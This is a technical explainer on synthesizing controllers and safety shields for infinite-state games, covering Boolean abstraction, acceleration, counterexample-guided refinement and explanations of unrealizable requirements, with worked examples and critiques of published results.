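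Their algorithm starts from this replacement and gradually removes the false freedom it introduces. It first solves the simplified game. If the system wins, the result also holds for the original game. If the environment wins, the algorithm checks whether the winning strategy depends on "remembered" values that differ from the real ones. If so, it adds a fact that rules out this mismatch and solves the game again.

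In one of their examples, the environment must keep *x* below 10, and the *y* that the system played one step earlier must exceed *x*. The system can win by playing *y* = 11 every time. In the simplified game, however, the environment wins by playing *x* = 9 and falsely setting the remembered *y* to 9. The algorithm then adds the fact that if the remembered value at the next step is below 10, the *y* played now is also below 10. This holds for every correct memory, and it lets the system win with *y* = 11.

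Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates when the variables have bounded ranges, such as 16-bit integers. Termination is not guaranteed for unbounded numbers. On 52 problems in integer arithmetic, most of them from earlier work, the algorithm solved 20 and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Finding the right facts takes most of the effort. When they supplied these facts by hand, one of their own examples took 2 seconds instead of 84.

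Another test used a water tank whose level must stay within bounds. The algorithm solved versions with very large bounds in about 15 seconds, while a translation of the same numbers into separate true-or-false variables timed out on all but the smallest versions. The tank model is unrealistic, though. The valves must change the level by more than a given amount, to allow for unseen rain and leaks, but because the level is a system variable, the winning strategy also determines how much rain falls.

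### Solving the game with the numbers kept

*Infinite-state synthesis* builds controllers for games in which numbers carry over from step to step and may have unlimited range. Heim and Dimitrova (2025), in *Issy*, describe a tool that accepts Boolean, integer and real variables. The designer lists the inputs, which the environment sets, and the state variables, whose next values the system picks within stated limits. A prime marks a next value, so the motion of the braking vehicle with half-second steps becomes

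*v*′ = *v* + 0.5*a* and *d*′ = *d* − 0.5*v* − 0.125*a*

Both equations are linear because the step length is constant. The designer only has to add the range of *a* and the requirement *d* ≥ 0, leaving the solver to find the stopping distance.

Issy also lets the designer combine such transition rules with temporal formulas. In Heim and Dimitrova's example, a system distributes load between two components. Neither load may exceed twice the other, and once new load stops arriving, the system must eventually bring both to zero. The rules for single moves are easier to write as transitions, and the long-term goal as a formula.

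The basic solving method uses the backward computation from the first section, but with formulas instead of lists of states. For the vehicle, the solver starts with the states where *d* < 0. In each round it adds the states from which every action leads into the set so far. After *n* rounds, with *t* = *n*/2, the set contains all states where *d* < *t* · *v* − 2.5*t*², provided the vehicle is still moving after *t* seconds of full braking. The table shows the distance in metres below which the solver has found that a crash is unavoidable.

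| Speed | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds | 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 m/s | 4.4 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 m/s | 9.4 | 17.5 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 m/s | 19.4 | 37.5 | 70 | 120 | 160 |

Each row settles at *v*²/(2*b*), which the solver reaches without using nonlinear formulas. For a vehicle with a top speed of 20 m/s, the computation takes eight rounds. If the model sets no top speed, every round changes the result for some higher speed, and the computation never ends.

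### Acceleration

The same thing happens with goals. Suppose a robot stands a whole number of metres from a charging station and can move one metre closer per step. The solver first finds that the robot can reach the station from 1 m, then from 2 m, then from 3 m, and so on. A person sees immediately that the robot can reach it from any distance, because each step can shorten the distance until it reaches zero.

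Heim and Dimitrova built this kind of reasoning into a solver in *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)* (2023). The solver looks for an *acceleration lemma*, which has three parts. The base is a set of states from which the player can already reach the target. The step describes progress, such as "the distance falls by at least one". The conclusion is the set of states from which repeated steps must end in the base. If the solver shows that the player can force a step from every state that is in the conclusion but not in the base, it adds all of these states at once. For the robot, one lemma covers every distance. In a safety game, the solver can use a lemma for the environment to show that a violation is unavoidable from infinitely many states.

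With real numbers, the step must have a minimum size, because a robot that halves its distance to the goal at every step keeps making progress but never arrives.

Finding the lemma is the hard part, because the player must be able to force progress against every move by the opponent. Issy searches for candidates by measuring the distance to the target set. This solved the load-balancing example, where an earlier tool would have had to find the whole formula for balanced loads by itself. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) describes a way to reduce the work by using a finite abstraction to pick out smaller parts of the game and applying acceleration there.

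Some games need more than one measure of progress. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) gives an example with two integers, *x* and *y*, where the system must reduce *y* to zero. While *x* is positive, the environment can prevent *y* from falling, but the system can then reduce *x*. Once *x* reaches zero, *y* falls by one and the environment sets *x* to any number. Neither *x* nor the sum of the two falls steadily, but progress can be proved because at every step either *y* falls, or *y* stays the same and *x* falls. Heim and Dimitrova report that existing tools failed on this game because there were too many possible arguments to search. Their method builds the combined argument from simpler lemmas.

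Acceleration also has limits. Heim and Dimitrova build their lemmas from linear inequalities, but no finite combination of these can describe the exact boundary for a vehicle without a top speed, because that boundary has infinitely many straight pieces. More generally, since the problem is undecidable, any method that never gives a wrong answer must fail to finish on some games. Heim and Dimitrova compare a dozen existing tools and methods and list only one approach as restricted to a decidable class, the LTL modulo theories of Rodríguez and Sánchez without the previous-value operator.

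### Refining an abstraction

*Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2025) combines an abstraction with reasoning about progress. In its example, the environment chooses a target floor for an elevator, and the controller can move the elevator one floor per step. The elevator must keep reaching its targets and never move with the door open, assuming the door keeps opening and closing. The abstraction records only whether the elevator is below, at or above the target. The environment can therefore keep the elevator below the target after each upward move, much as it could place the robot anywhere in a region.

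Adding the condition "at most one floor below" exposes a false claim only when the elevator is one floor away, and a building of unlimited height would need a new condition for every floor. The tool instead examines the loop in the environment's strategy, which raises the elevator by one floor while it is below the target. It proves that this loop must end and adds that fact to the abstraction. After adding a second fact for downward movement, the tool finds a controller. Azzopardi and colleagues report that no other tool could solve this example.

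The newer version of *sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026) accepts numeric inputs, which the earlier one did not, and lets the controller choose among several possible next values. It handles only linear integer arithmetic, so the designer would have to describe a vehicle in whole units and without squared terms such as *v*².

They also describe a game on which the standard method never finishes. In the first phase, the controller can raise or lower an integer *x* by one, and it can enter the second phase when *x* is at least zero. There the environment adds any integer to *x*. The controller must reach the second phase and keep *x* below 10 throughout. It can't, because the environment can add 10. But in the standard abstraction, the environment also has to report correctly whether *x* is negative. If the controller lowers *x* a thousand times and then raises it again, the environment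 must report the exact step at which *x* returns to zero. That requires counting without limit, for which no finite list of conditions is enough.

The remedy is to let the controller make these reports. It loses even with this extra freedom, because the environment adds 10 whenever the second phase begins, so the tool can safely conclude that the original requirement is unrealizable. A "realizable" verdict can be trusted when the environment has the extra freedom, and an "unrealizable" verdict can be trusted when the system has it.

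The same idea would work for the robot on the 3 m track if the robot could choose where in each region it lands. With a limit of 1 m per step, it would still lose because no point in C is within 1 m of A, and this proves that the real robot can't meet the requirement either. With a limit of 1.2 m, it would win, but it would lose in the version that favours the environment. These two results don't show whether the real robot can meet the requirement, so the designer has to use smaller cells.

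## Reducing the numeric requirement to a finite game

Dividing a track into regions can leave the designer unable to determine whether the requirement is realizable, because the finite game may contain moves that the real one doesn't. Boolean abstraction, which Rodríguez and Sánchez introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by producing an LTL requirement that is realizable exactly when the original is. The method applies only to requirements without the previous-value operator.

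The temporal operators apply only to the literals' truth values, so two traces that give the literals the same truth values at every step satisfy the same requirements, even if all their numbers differ. Three literals have only eight combinations of true and false, although *x* and *y* may have infinitely many values. The method must determine which of these combinations the system can produce after each input.

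### Replacing the literals

In an example from Rodríguez and colleagues' paper on shields, the environment picks an integer *x* and the system picks an integer *y*.

always ((*x* < 10 → next (*y* > 9)) and (*x* ≥ 10 → *y* ≤ *x*))

The first step is to replace each literal with a proposition. Let *p* stand for *x* < 10, *q* for *y* > 9 and *s* for *y* ≤ *x*. The condition *x* ≥ 10 is the negation of *x* < 10, so it becomes "not *p*":

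always ((*p* → next *q*) and (not *p* → *s*))

This formula no longer encodes how the propositions depend on each other. A system that can set *q* and *s* freely wins by making both true at every step, but when *x* is 9, no integer *y* is both greater than 9 and at most *x*.

This loss can change which player wins. If the second rule required *y* < *x* instead of *y* ≤ *x*, the translated formula would look the same, but the environment would win the numeric game by playing 9 and then 10, much as it won with 1 and 2 in the second section. The translation therefore needs a second part that describes which combinations are possible after each input.

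### Listing the choices

A *choice* is one assignment of true or false to all the literals in the requirement. If a choice makes the literals *l*₁ to *l*ₘ true and the remaining ones, up to *l*ₙ, false, its formula is

*C*(*x*, *y*) = *l*₁ ∧ … ∧ *l*ₘ ∧ ¬*l*ₘ₊₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*l*ₙ

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The table lists the eight choices in the example. The last two columns give the values of *x* for which some *y* produces the choice.

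| Choice | *x* < 10 | *y* > 9 | *y* ≤ *x* | Possible over the integers if | Possible over the reals if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | never | 9 < *x* < 10 |
| 2 | true | true | false | *x* ≤ 9 | *x* < 10 |
| 3 | true | false | true | *x* ≤ 9 | *x* < 10 |
| 4 | true | false | false | *x* ≤ 8 | *x* < 9 |
| 5 | false | true | true | *x* ≥ 10 | *x* ≥ 10 |
| 6 | false | true | false | *x* ≥ 10 | *x* ≥ 10 |
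| 7 | false | false | true | *x* ≥ 10 | *x* ≥ 10 |
| 8 | false | false | false | never | never |

Choice 4, for example, needs a *y* above *x* but at most 9. When *x* is 8, *y* = 9 works, but when *x* is 9, no *y* works. Choice 8 is impossible because *y* would have to be at most 9 and also above an *x* of at least 10.

### Finding the valid reactions

A *reaction* is the set of choices the system can bring about after a given input. To test whether a set of choices is a reaction to any input, the method writes a formula with two parts. For each choice in the set, some *y* must produce it. For each choice outside the set, every *y* must fail to produce it. If *C*₁ to *C*ₖ are the choices in the set and *D*₁ to *D*ₘ are all the others, the formula is

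*R*(*x*) = ∃*y* *C*₁(*x*, *y*) ∧ … ∧ ∃*y* *C*ₖ(*x*, *y*) ∧ ∀*y* ¬*D*₁(*x*, *y*) ∧ … ∧ ∀*y* ¬*D*ₘ(*x*, *y*)

where ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". The reaction is *valid* if at least one *x* satisfies *R*(*x*), and an SMT solver can check this in any theory that is decidable for such formulas.

The input *x* = 9 satisfies the formula for the set {2, 3}, because *y* = 10 produces choice 2, *y* = 9 produces choice 3, and no *y* produces any of the other six choices. No input satisfies the formula for {3, 4}, because every input that allows choice 4 also allows choice 2. The set {2, 5} also fails, because it would need an *x* both below 10 and at least 10.

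Eight choices form 255 non-empty sets. (The empty set is never valid, since any *y* the system plays produces some choice.) Over the integers, only three of the 255 are valid reactions:

| Input | Reaction | Outputs that produce the choices, in order |
|---|---|---|
| *x* ≤ 8 | {2, 3, 4} | *y* = 10, *y* = *x*, *y* = 9 |
| *x* = 9 | {2, 3} | *y* = 10, *y* = 9 |
| *x* ≥ 10 | {5, 6, 7} | *y* = 10, *y* = *x* + 1, *y* = 9 |

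Each input belongs to exactly one reaction, because *x* alone determines which choices are possible. The infinitely many inputs therefore reduce to three cases. In the printed example, Rodríguez and colleagues label the reaction {2, 3} as *x* < 10, but this is a slip, since that reaction holds only at *x* = 9.

The reals add a fourth reaction, {1, 2, 3}, for *x* strictly between 9 and 10. At *x* = 9.7, for example, *y* = 9.5 makes all three literals true, which no integer *y* can do. Choice 4 is impossible for these *x*, because *y* would have to be above *x* and at most 9. The input *x* = 9 still has the reaction {2, 3}, and {2, 3, 4} now covers every real *x* below 9.

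### Tying the propositions together

The environment now receives one new proposition for each valid reaction. Over the integers, these are *e*₁ for *x* ≤ 8, *e*₂ for *x* = 9 and *e*₃ for *x* ≥ 10. The second part of the translation states what each of them allows:

always (exactly one of *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ is true → ((*e*₁ → choice 2, 3 or 4) and (*e*₂ → choice 2 or 3) and (*e*₃ → choice 5, 6 or 7)))

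Here "choice 2" is short for "*p* and *q* and not *s*", and so on. Although the system sets *p*, *q* and *s*, the environment's move determines whether *x* is below 10, because *p* is true in every choice that *e*₁ or *e*₂ allows and false in every choice that *e*₃ allows. The environment gains nothing by setting two of its propositions at once, because the formula then lets the system pick any of the eight choices.

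The complete translation is an ordinary LTL requirement with six propositions, which existing synthesis tools can solve. The new part restricts only single steps, so the translation of a safety requirement is also a safety requirement. The environment can give the number of the reaction in binary, so eight propositions are enough for 256 reactions.

The finite game in the example is small enough to solve by hand. The system only needs to remember whether the previous *x* was below 10, in which case *q* must be true now. After *e*₁ or *e*₂ it can always pick choice 2, which makes *q* true. After *e*₃ it can pick choice 5, which makes both *q* and *s* true. The requirement is therefore realizable. Setting *y* = 10 produces both of these choices, so the system can win the original game by playing 10 at every step.

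The second part of the translation also handles the stricter rule *y* < *x*. If *s* stands for *y* < *x*, the reaction to *x* = 10 is {6, 7}, and neither choice makes both *q* and *s* true. The environment can therefore win by playing 9 and then 10, as in the numeric game.

### Why both games have the same winner

If the system has a winning strategy in the finite game, it can also win the numeric game. When the environment plays a number *x*, the system finds the reaction that *x* belongs to, and the finite strategy picks a choice from that reaction. By the definition of a reaction, some *y* produces this choice, so the system plays that *y*. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024) build working controllers this way in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*.

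Suppose instead that the system has a winning strategy in the numeric game. When the environment sets *e*₂ in the finite game, the system picks an input that belongs to this reaction, here 9. Such an input always exists because the method keeps only valid reactions. The numeric strategy gives some *y* for this input, and the system then plays the choice that *y* produces in the finite game. That choice belongs to the reaction, so the move is legal.

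In both directions, each literal has the same truth value as its proposition at every step, so the numeric requirement holds exactly when the translated one does.

The argument fails if a literal contains prev *x*. Whether the system can make "*y* ≤ *x* and *y* > prev *x*" true depends on both *x* and prev *x*, and the finite game does not store prev *x*.

### Leaving out reactions

After *x* = 9 the system has choices 2 and 3, and after *x* ≤ 8 it also has choice 4. Any answer that works after *x* = 9 also works after a smaller input, so an environment that can win by playing 8 can also win by playing 9. The translation can therefore omit *e*₁ without changing the verdict. Rodríguez and colleagues explain a similar omission in their work on unrealizable shields by saying that a "clever" environment never plays the more generous move.

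A valid reaction is *minimal* if no other valid reaction is a proper subset of it. The example has two minimal reactions, {2, 3} and {5, 6, 7}. These are also the only minimal reactions over the reals, because {1, 2, 3} contains {2, 3}.

Rodríguez and colleagues proved that the verdict stays correct as long as the list contains all the minimal reactions and nothing invalid. They also give a test for a shortened list, which requires every input to allow all the choices of at least one reaction on the list. The input *x* = 0 meets this requirement because it allows choices 2 and 3, although its own reaction is no longer on the list.

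Keeping only the minimal reactions can make the list much shorter. For example, a rule might compare a robot's speed with ten distance readings, using ten literals of the form speed ≤ *dᵢ*, in a model that sets no limits on speed. As the speed rises, the literals become false in order from the shortest distance to the longest. Ten distances can be ordered in about 102 million ways, counting ties, and each order has its own valid reaction. Only the reaction for ten equal distances is minimal. In that case the literals are either all true or all false, and the system can produce these two combinations after any other input too. The short list gives the right verdict, but a shield built from it may override safe actions.

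### What the search costs

With *n* literals there are 2ⁿ choices. Each set may include or exclude each choice, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 non-empty sets to test. Adding one literal roughly squares this number.

Rodríguez and Sánchez measured the running time on an artificial requirement, adding one literal at a time. A dash means that the run timed out or that they report no time for it.

| Literals | Choices | Non-empty sets | Testing every set (s) | Single search (s) | Nested search (s) |
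|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 8 | 255 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 | 2,842 | 109 | 17 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | – | 7,151 | 69 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | – | – | 402 |
| 7 | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | – | – | 3,596 |

With four literals, testing every set took about 47 minutes, at 23 sets a second. At that speed, five literals would take almost six years.

The faster algorithms use a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a Boolean formula. The formula has one variable per choice and describes the sets of choices that the algorithm still has to consider. The SAT solver finds one of these sets, the SMT solver tests it, and the algorithm adds constraints to the formula to exclude every set that the result rules out.

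Once the algorithm finds a valid reaction, it can skip every larger set that contains it, because the verdict doesn't depend on those sets. For example, after finding {2, 3}, it can skip the 63 other sets that contain both choices.

If the algorithm finds why a set is invalid, it can rule out many other sets too. Suppose the SAT solver proposes {3, 6}. The single search checks whether excluding choices 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 is enough to cause the contradiction. It is, because no input excludes all six at once. But this rules out only {3}, {6} and {3, 6}.

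The nested search looks for smaller contradictions by using a second SAT solver to ignore some of the conditions and testing whether the rest still contradict one another. When it ignores most of the exclusions, it finds that no input excludes both 2 and 5, because every *x* below 10 allows choice 2 and every other *x* allows choice 5. Similarly, no input allows both 3 and 6. Together these facts rule out 111 of the 255 sets. Finding each smaller contradiction takes extra queries to the SMT solver, so Rodríguez and Sánchez limit how long the inner search may run. With six literals, the nested search needed 14,733 queries instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

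### Splitting a requirement into clusters

In many requirements, the literals fall into groups that share no variables with each other. The values in one group don't affect those in another, so the method can process each group, or *cluster*, separately. In Rodríguez and Sánchez's tests, the requirement for a freight elevator has 16 literals in clusters of seven, four, three and two. The clusters have 128 + 16 + 8 + 4 = 156 choices in total, compared with 65,536 when all 16 literals are processed together.

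How the designer writes a rule affects how well its literals split into clusters. The second section's rule against right turns uses the literals *dᵢ* ≤ *Tᵢ* and turn ≤ 0. No two of these share a variable, so each forms a separate cluster, however many beams the robot has. But the literals speed ≤ *dᵢ* all contain the speed, so they form a single cluster that covers every beam.

The tests also included requirements for an autonomous train, a charging system for electric vehicles, a food processor, a USB safeguard and a set of aviation sensors. The largest cluster, from the train, had 12 literals and took the nested search 6,571 seconds, or almost two hours. The number of literals is only a rough guide to the time, because another train cluster took 4,144 seconds with just five. Times also varied between repeated runs, and the slowest run on the artificial requirement with five literals took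 almost three times as long as the average.

Solving the finished LTL requirement was easy by comparison, and the synthesis tool Strix took less than seven seconds in every case, even with 256 reactions. Rodríguez and Sánchez also tried AbsSynthe, which solved the smallest artificial example in 0.06 seconds, compared with 4.12 seconds for Strix. But converting requirements with many reactions into AbsSynthe's input format took so long that those runs timed out.

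Some of the published reaction counts do not fit the literals printed in the same paper. For the artificial requirement with seven literals, the results table lists one reaction for one run and 45 for another. Five literals involve only *x*, and they divide the integers into six ranges, with cuts after 0, 5, 9, 15 and 19. Inputs from different ranges never share a choice, so a correct translation needs at least six reactions. The other two literals, *y* > −2 and *y* < *x*, raise the total to at most eight, so neither 1 nor 45 can be right. The method's correctness proof doesn't depend on these numbers, but the reported times are weaker evidence if the prototype's translations were wrong.

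### Adding dependencies only when needed

Boolean abstraction works out all the dependencies between the literals before it solves the game. The counterexample-guided method that Rodríguez and colleagues published in 2025 solves the game first and works out dependencies afterwards. The previous section described how this method corrects the environment's memory of earlier values. The method also contains a procedure for requirements without the previous-value operator, which is a direct alternative to Boolean abstraction.

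The method starts with the translation without reactions. The environment controls the propositions for literals that contain only environment variables, and the system controls all others. An LTL tool solves this game and returns a winning strategy, and the SMT solver checks each move in the strategy. If the system wins, every input that matches the environment's part of the move must have a matching output. If the environment wins, at least one input must match its part of the move. When a move fails the check, the method adds a formula that rules it out and solves the game again.

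In the example with *x* and *y* as integers, the environment controls *p*, and the system controls *q* and *s*. Suppose the LTL tool first returns the strategy that makes *q* and *s* true at every step. The SMT solver rejects this for *x* below 10, because no integer is above 9 and at most *x*. The two literals can be true together only if *x* ≥ 10, so the method adds

always ((*q* and *s*) → not *p*)

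In the next round, the system can still win by making *q* true and *s* false when *x* is below 10, and making both true otherwise. An output of 10 works in both cases, so the strategy passes the check. The method needed one dependency and no list of reactions.

Over the reals, the method needs one more round. The literals *y* > 9 and *y* ≤ *x* can now be true together exactly when *x* > 9. This condition is not in the original requirement, so the method adds it as a new environment proposition, *u*, along with the constraint "(*q* and *s*) → *u*". The environment wins the second round by making *p* true, which forces *q* to be true at the next step, and then making both *p* and *u* false. The system then needs both *q* and *s*, but the new constraint forbids this when *u* is false. The environment's second move would need an *x* that is at least 10 and at most 9, so the SMT solver rejects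 it. The method adds the assumption that *p* and *u* are never both false, and the system wins the third round.

The process always ends because a finite set of literals allows only finitely many such corrections. The number of corrections grows exponentially in the worst case, but a particular game may need very few.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on 25 requirements from the earlier industrial examples, including the elevator and the train. It took 1 second on 24 of them and 2 seconds on the complete train requirement. The older method exceeded the 12-hour limit on eight.

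The eight failures make the older method look worse than it is, because each combines several clusters into a single problem. The complete elevator requirement timed out, but the times for its four clusters add up to only 33 seconds. For the train, the times for its eight clusters add up to about three hours, compared with 2 seconds for the newer method. The cluster times were published in 2023 and may come from a different computer, but the difference is still very large. Splitting can't help with a requirement whose literals all share variables, and the newer method has the clearer advantage there.

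*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) points out that Boolean abstraction computes the whole translation in advance, without calling an LTL tool. This helps when a requirement changes, because the reactions depend only on the literals and the theory, not on the temporal operators. If a designer extends a deadline from two steps to three but keeps the same literals, the list of reactions stays the same and only the LTL tool has to run again. With the counterexample-guided method, the dependencies from the first run remain true, but the new requirement may lead to a different strategy with new errors, so the checking has to start again.

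## Checking that a safe action always exists, and repairing the requirement when it does not

An engineer could skip the game and give the shield only an SMT solver, which looks for a legal output at each step. With the integer requirement on *x* and *y* from the second section, this works until *x* goes from 1 to 2, when no integer output is legal. The motor still needs a command, so the shield can pass on the policy's proposal, repeat the last output or switch the motor off, but each of these breaks the requirement. A realizability check before deployment reveals this problem while the designer can still fix it.

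Checking that the rules don't contradict each other is not enough. Take an environment variable *x*, a system variable *y* and two rules:

always (*y* > *x*)
always (*y* < 10)

These rules are *satisfiable*, meaning that at least one trace obeys both, for example the one with *x* = 3 and *y* = 4 at every step. But they are unrealizable, because the environment can set *x* = 10. A satisfiability check lets the solver choose the sensor readings as well as the actions, so it can choose readings that allow both rules to be met.

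A shield can also get stuck on a realizable requirement if it permits moves that leave the winning region, as the braking vehicle's shield did when it checked only the next position. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term *non-blocking* for a shield without this defect. Such a shield allows at least one action at the start, and whatever the environment does, every action it allows leads to a state where it again allows at least one. A policy that obeys the shield therefore always has an allowed action.

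*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes realizability checks on the requirements for another machine, a robot that helps people dress. Engineers wrote the requirements in FRET, a tool that turns structured English into temporal logic. FRET splits the requirements into related groups and checks each group separately, which saves time without missing conflicts. It found requirements that no robot could meet together, so the engineers changed them and ran the check again. The check ignores probabilities in the requirements, so it treats "with probability 0.95" as "always" and may report a conflict that is not in the original requirements.

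### Searching for the environment's winning moves

A designer cannot tell from the verdict "unrealizable" what to change. A synthesis tool can produce the environment's winning strategy, but this is an automaton that covers everything the system might do, and it soon becomes unreadable. In their work on unrealizable shields, Rodríguez and colleagues note that shield requirements are usually unrealizable, and they look for a short series of environment moves that explains why.

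Their method makes *k* copies of the requirement, one for each of the first *k* steps, with separate variables for each step. It then asks a solver whether some series of inputs defeats every series of outputs:

∃*x*₀ … *x*ₖ₋₁ ∀*y*₀ … *y*ₖ₋₁ ¬(*φ*₀ ∧ … ∧ *φ*ₖ₋₁)

Here *φ*ᵢ contains the rules as they apply at step *i*. Any condition on a step after the last copy counts as satisfied, because the system has not violated it yet. The search starts with *k* = 1 and adds a step whenever the solver finds nothing, up to a limit the designer sets.

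For the integer requirement, the first rule is "if *x* is below 2, the next *y* is above 1". With one step, this rule drops out. The second rule remains, and it requires *y*₀ < *x*₀ if *x*₀ is at least 2. The system can always answer with *y*₀ = *x*₀ − 1, so the solver finds no winning input. With two steps, the solver has to defeat three conditions:

- if *x*₀ < 2, then *y*₁ > 1
- if *x*₀ ≥ 2, then *y*₀ < *x*₀
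- if *x*₁ ≥ 2, then *y*₁ < *x*₁

It returns *x*₀ = 1 and *x*₁ = 2. With these values, the first and third conditions require a *y*₁ strictly between 1 and 2, so the designer can see which two rules conflict.

The inputs −50 and 2 would also win, but a jump from −50 to 2 may look like a sensor fault rather than a real problem. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest asking for the winning inputs that best meet a further criterion of the designer's choice, such as small changes between steps.

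Over the reals, the search finds nothing at any length, because *y* = 1.5 satisfies the requirement for every series of inputs. The method therefore stops at its limit and returns "uncertain". It can prove that a requirement is unrealizable, but proving that one is realizable still requires solving the game.

### Strategies that watch the system

In the formula above, the environment commits to all its inputs before the system picks any output. It therefore has to beat a system that knows the future, and many unrealizable requirements have no such series of inputs. One is the rule that *y* must be positive exactly when the next *x* will be:

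always (*y* > 0 ↔ next (*x* > 0))

No shield can predict the next reading, so this requirement is unrealizable. But for any fixed series of inputs, some series of outputs matches it, so the search fails at every length.

The remedy is to let the environment look at each output before it picks the next input. Rodríguez and colleagues call the resulting strategies *conditional*, and the fixed series *unconditional*. The formula now alternates:

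∃*x*₀ ∀*y*₀ ∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ … ¬(*φ*₀ ∧ … ∧ *φ*ₖ₋₁)

The answer is a number for *x*₀ and a function for each later input. Each function, called a Skolem function, returns a suitable value for every possible case. For the prediction rule, the environment wins in two steps by setting *x*₁ to 0 if *y*₀ is positive and to 1 otherwise.

Rodríguez and colleagues compare the two kinds of strategy on a requirement with four rules, which apply at every step. All numbers are integers.

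| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A | *x* < 5 | *y* > 9 three steps later |
| B | 5 ≤ *x* < 10 | next *y* > 9 if *y* is negative now; next *y* ≤ 9 otherwise |
| C | 10 ≤ *x* ≤ 15 | *y* < *x* |
| D | *x* > 15 | *y* > *x* |

A fixed series needs four steps. The environment plays 0, then any two numbers, then 10. Rule A requires *y*₃ > 9 and rule C requires *y*₃ < 10.

An environment that watches the system needs only two. It plays *x*₀ = 7 and looks at *y*₀. If *y*₀ is negative, rule B requires *y*₁ > 9, and the environment plays 10 so that rule C requires *y*₁ < 10. If *y*₀ is zero or more, rule B requires *y*₁ ≤ 9, and the environment plays 18 so that rule D requires *y*₁ > 18. Its second move is therefore

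*x*₁ = 10 if *y*₀ < 0, and *x*₁ = 18 if *y*₀ ≥ 0

The published function mistakenly divides the cases at 5 instead of 0. With that function, the environment would answer *y*₀ = 3 with 10, and the system could avoid losing by playing *y*₁ = 9. According to the text, the environment can also choose any input from 10 to 15 after a negative *y*₀, but it wins only with 10, since the system can answer 11 with 10.

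If a safety requirement in LTL modulo theories without the previous-value operator is unrealizable, a search that lets the environment watch the system's moves always succeeds at some length. Rodríguez and colleagues prefer explanations that are shorter and in which the environment watches less often. They have no general answer for cases like this one, where the two aims conflict. They point out that the two kinds of explanation can reveal different causes. A designer who sees only the four-step series might delete rule A. No fixed series of any length would then win, but the environment could still win in two steps by watching, because that strategy never used rule A.

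### Running the search

A solver for quantified arithmetic can process these formulas directly. The alternative is to apply Boolean abstraction first and then search the finite game. This search is written as a *quantified Boolean formula* (QBF), in which "there exists" and "for all" apply only to true-or-false variables. For the integer requirement, the QBF solver returns "*x* is below 2" followed by "*x* equals 2", and an SMT solver fills in the values 1 and 2. Both searches find explanations of the same length.

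Once the abstraction exists, every QBF query finishes. Queries in the direct encoding may not finish in some theories, but this encoding can also be used where building the abstraction may not finish. In nonlinear integer arithmetic, for instance, a solver may run forever, but any series of inputs it returns is a valid explanation.

Rodríguez and colleagues timed both encodings on eight industrial requirements, each in two versions. Some need many steps, because a requirement with deadlines of both 0.2 and 20 seconds takes 100 steps to cover. The table gives the average time in seconds for fixed series, including the abstraction.

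| Steps | Abstraction and QBF | Direct arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that QBF soon becomes faster, but this is true only if the abstraction time is excluded. Even the tie at 100 steps is doubtful. The abstraction took 3 to 7 seconds in these tests, compared with hours for the train in the 2023 tests. The arithmetic times are also more regular than measured times usually are. In all 16 cases, the time for 50 steps is exactly twice the time for 10, and in 14 of them the time for 100 steps is exactly 22 times the time for 50.

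The search takes far longer when the environment is allowed to watch. With ten steps, the QBF search finished all 16 cases but took between 6 and 89 minutes, while the arithmetic search finished only 11. With 20 steps, the QBF search finished eight cases and the arithmetic search finished three. The few seconds needed for the abstraction hardly matter compared with these times, so QBF is the better choice here.

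### A drone in the wind

Rodríguez and colleagues' case study uses a simulated drone that has to reach a goal in a square area with four circular danger zones. In each step, the drone can accelerate by between −1 and 1 along each axis, which moves it by half that amount. Turbulence adds up to 0.6 along each axis. The simulator draws the turbulence at random, but in the realizability game the environment picks it and can always pick the worst value.

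The developers in this scenario find that their shield is unrealizable, and the search gives them two explanations. In the first, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. This can happen because a drone that can move only 0.5 per step can't hold its position against a wind of 0.6. In the second, the drone recovers from one gust, but a stronger one from the opposite direction drives it into an obstacle. The first explanation suggests that the model's wind is too strong, and the second that it changes direction unrealistically fast. Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate both with drawings but don't give the formula or the winning winds, so the example shows what the method is for, while the evidence of how well it works comes from the timings.

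### Weakening a rule

The simplest repair is to weaken the requirement. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines one formula as weaker than another if it accepts every trace the other accepts, and more. In the integer requirement, changing "the next *y* must be above 1" to "above 0" weakens the first rule, and the system can then play *y* = 1 at every step. Changing *y* < *x* to *y* ≤ *x* in the second rule also works, with *y* = 2. Neither repaired requirement is weaker than the other, because after inputs 1 and 2 the first accepts only *y* = 1 and the second only *y* = 2. Logic alone therefore can't show which repair gives up less, so the designer has to know what a value of 1 or 2 does to the machine.

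The repair is dangerous if the old rule was needed. For example, if *y* must be above 1 to keep a pump from overheating, the repaired shield will let the pump overheat and the tool will report success.

A change that only weakens the system's rules can't cause a new conflict, because any strategy that met the old requirement also meets the new one. But many edits also tighten the rules in some cases. Moving a threshold, for example, may relax a rule for some inputs and tighten it for others. *Plenty to FRET About* warns that changing one requirement may cause conflicts elsewhere and recommends repeating the check after each change.

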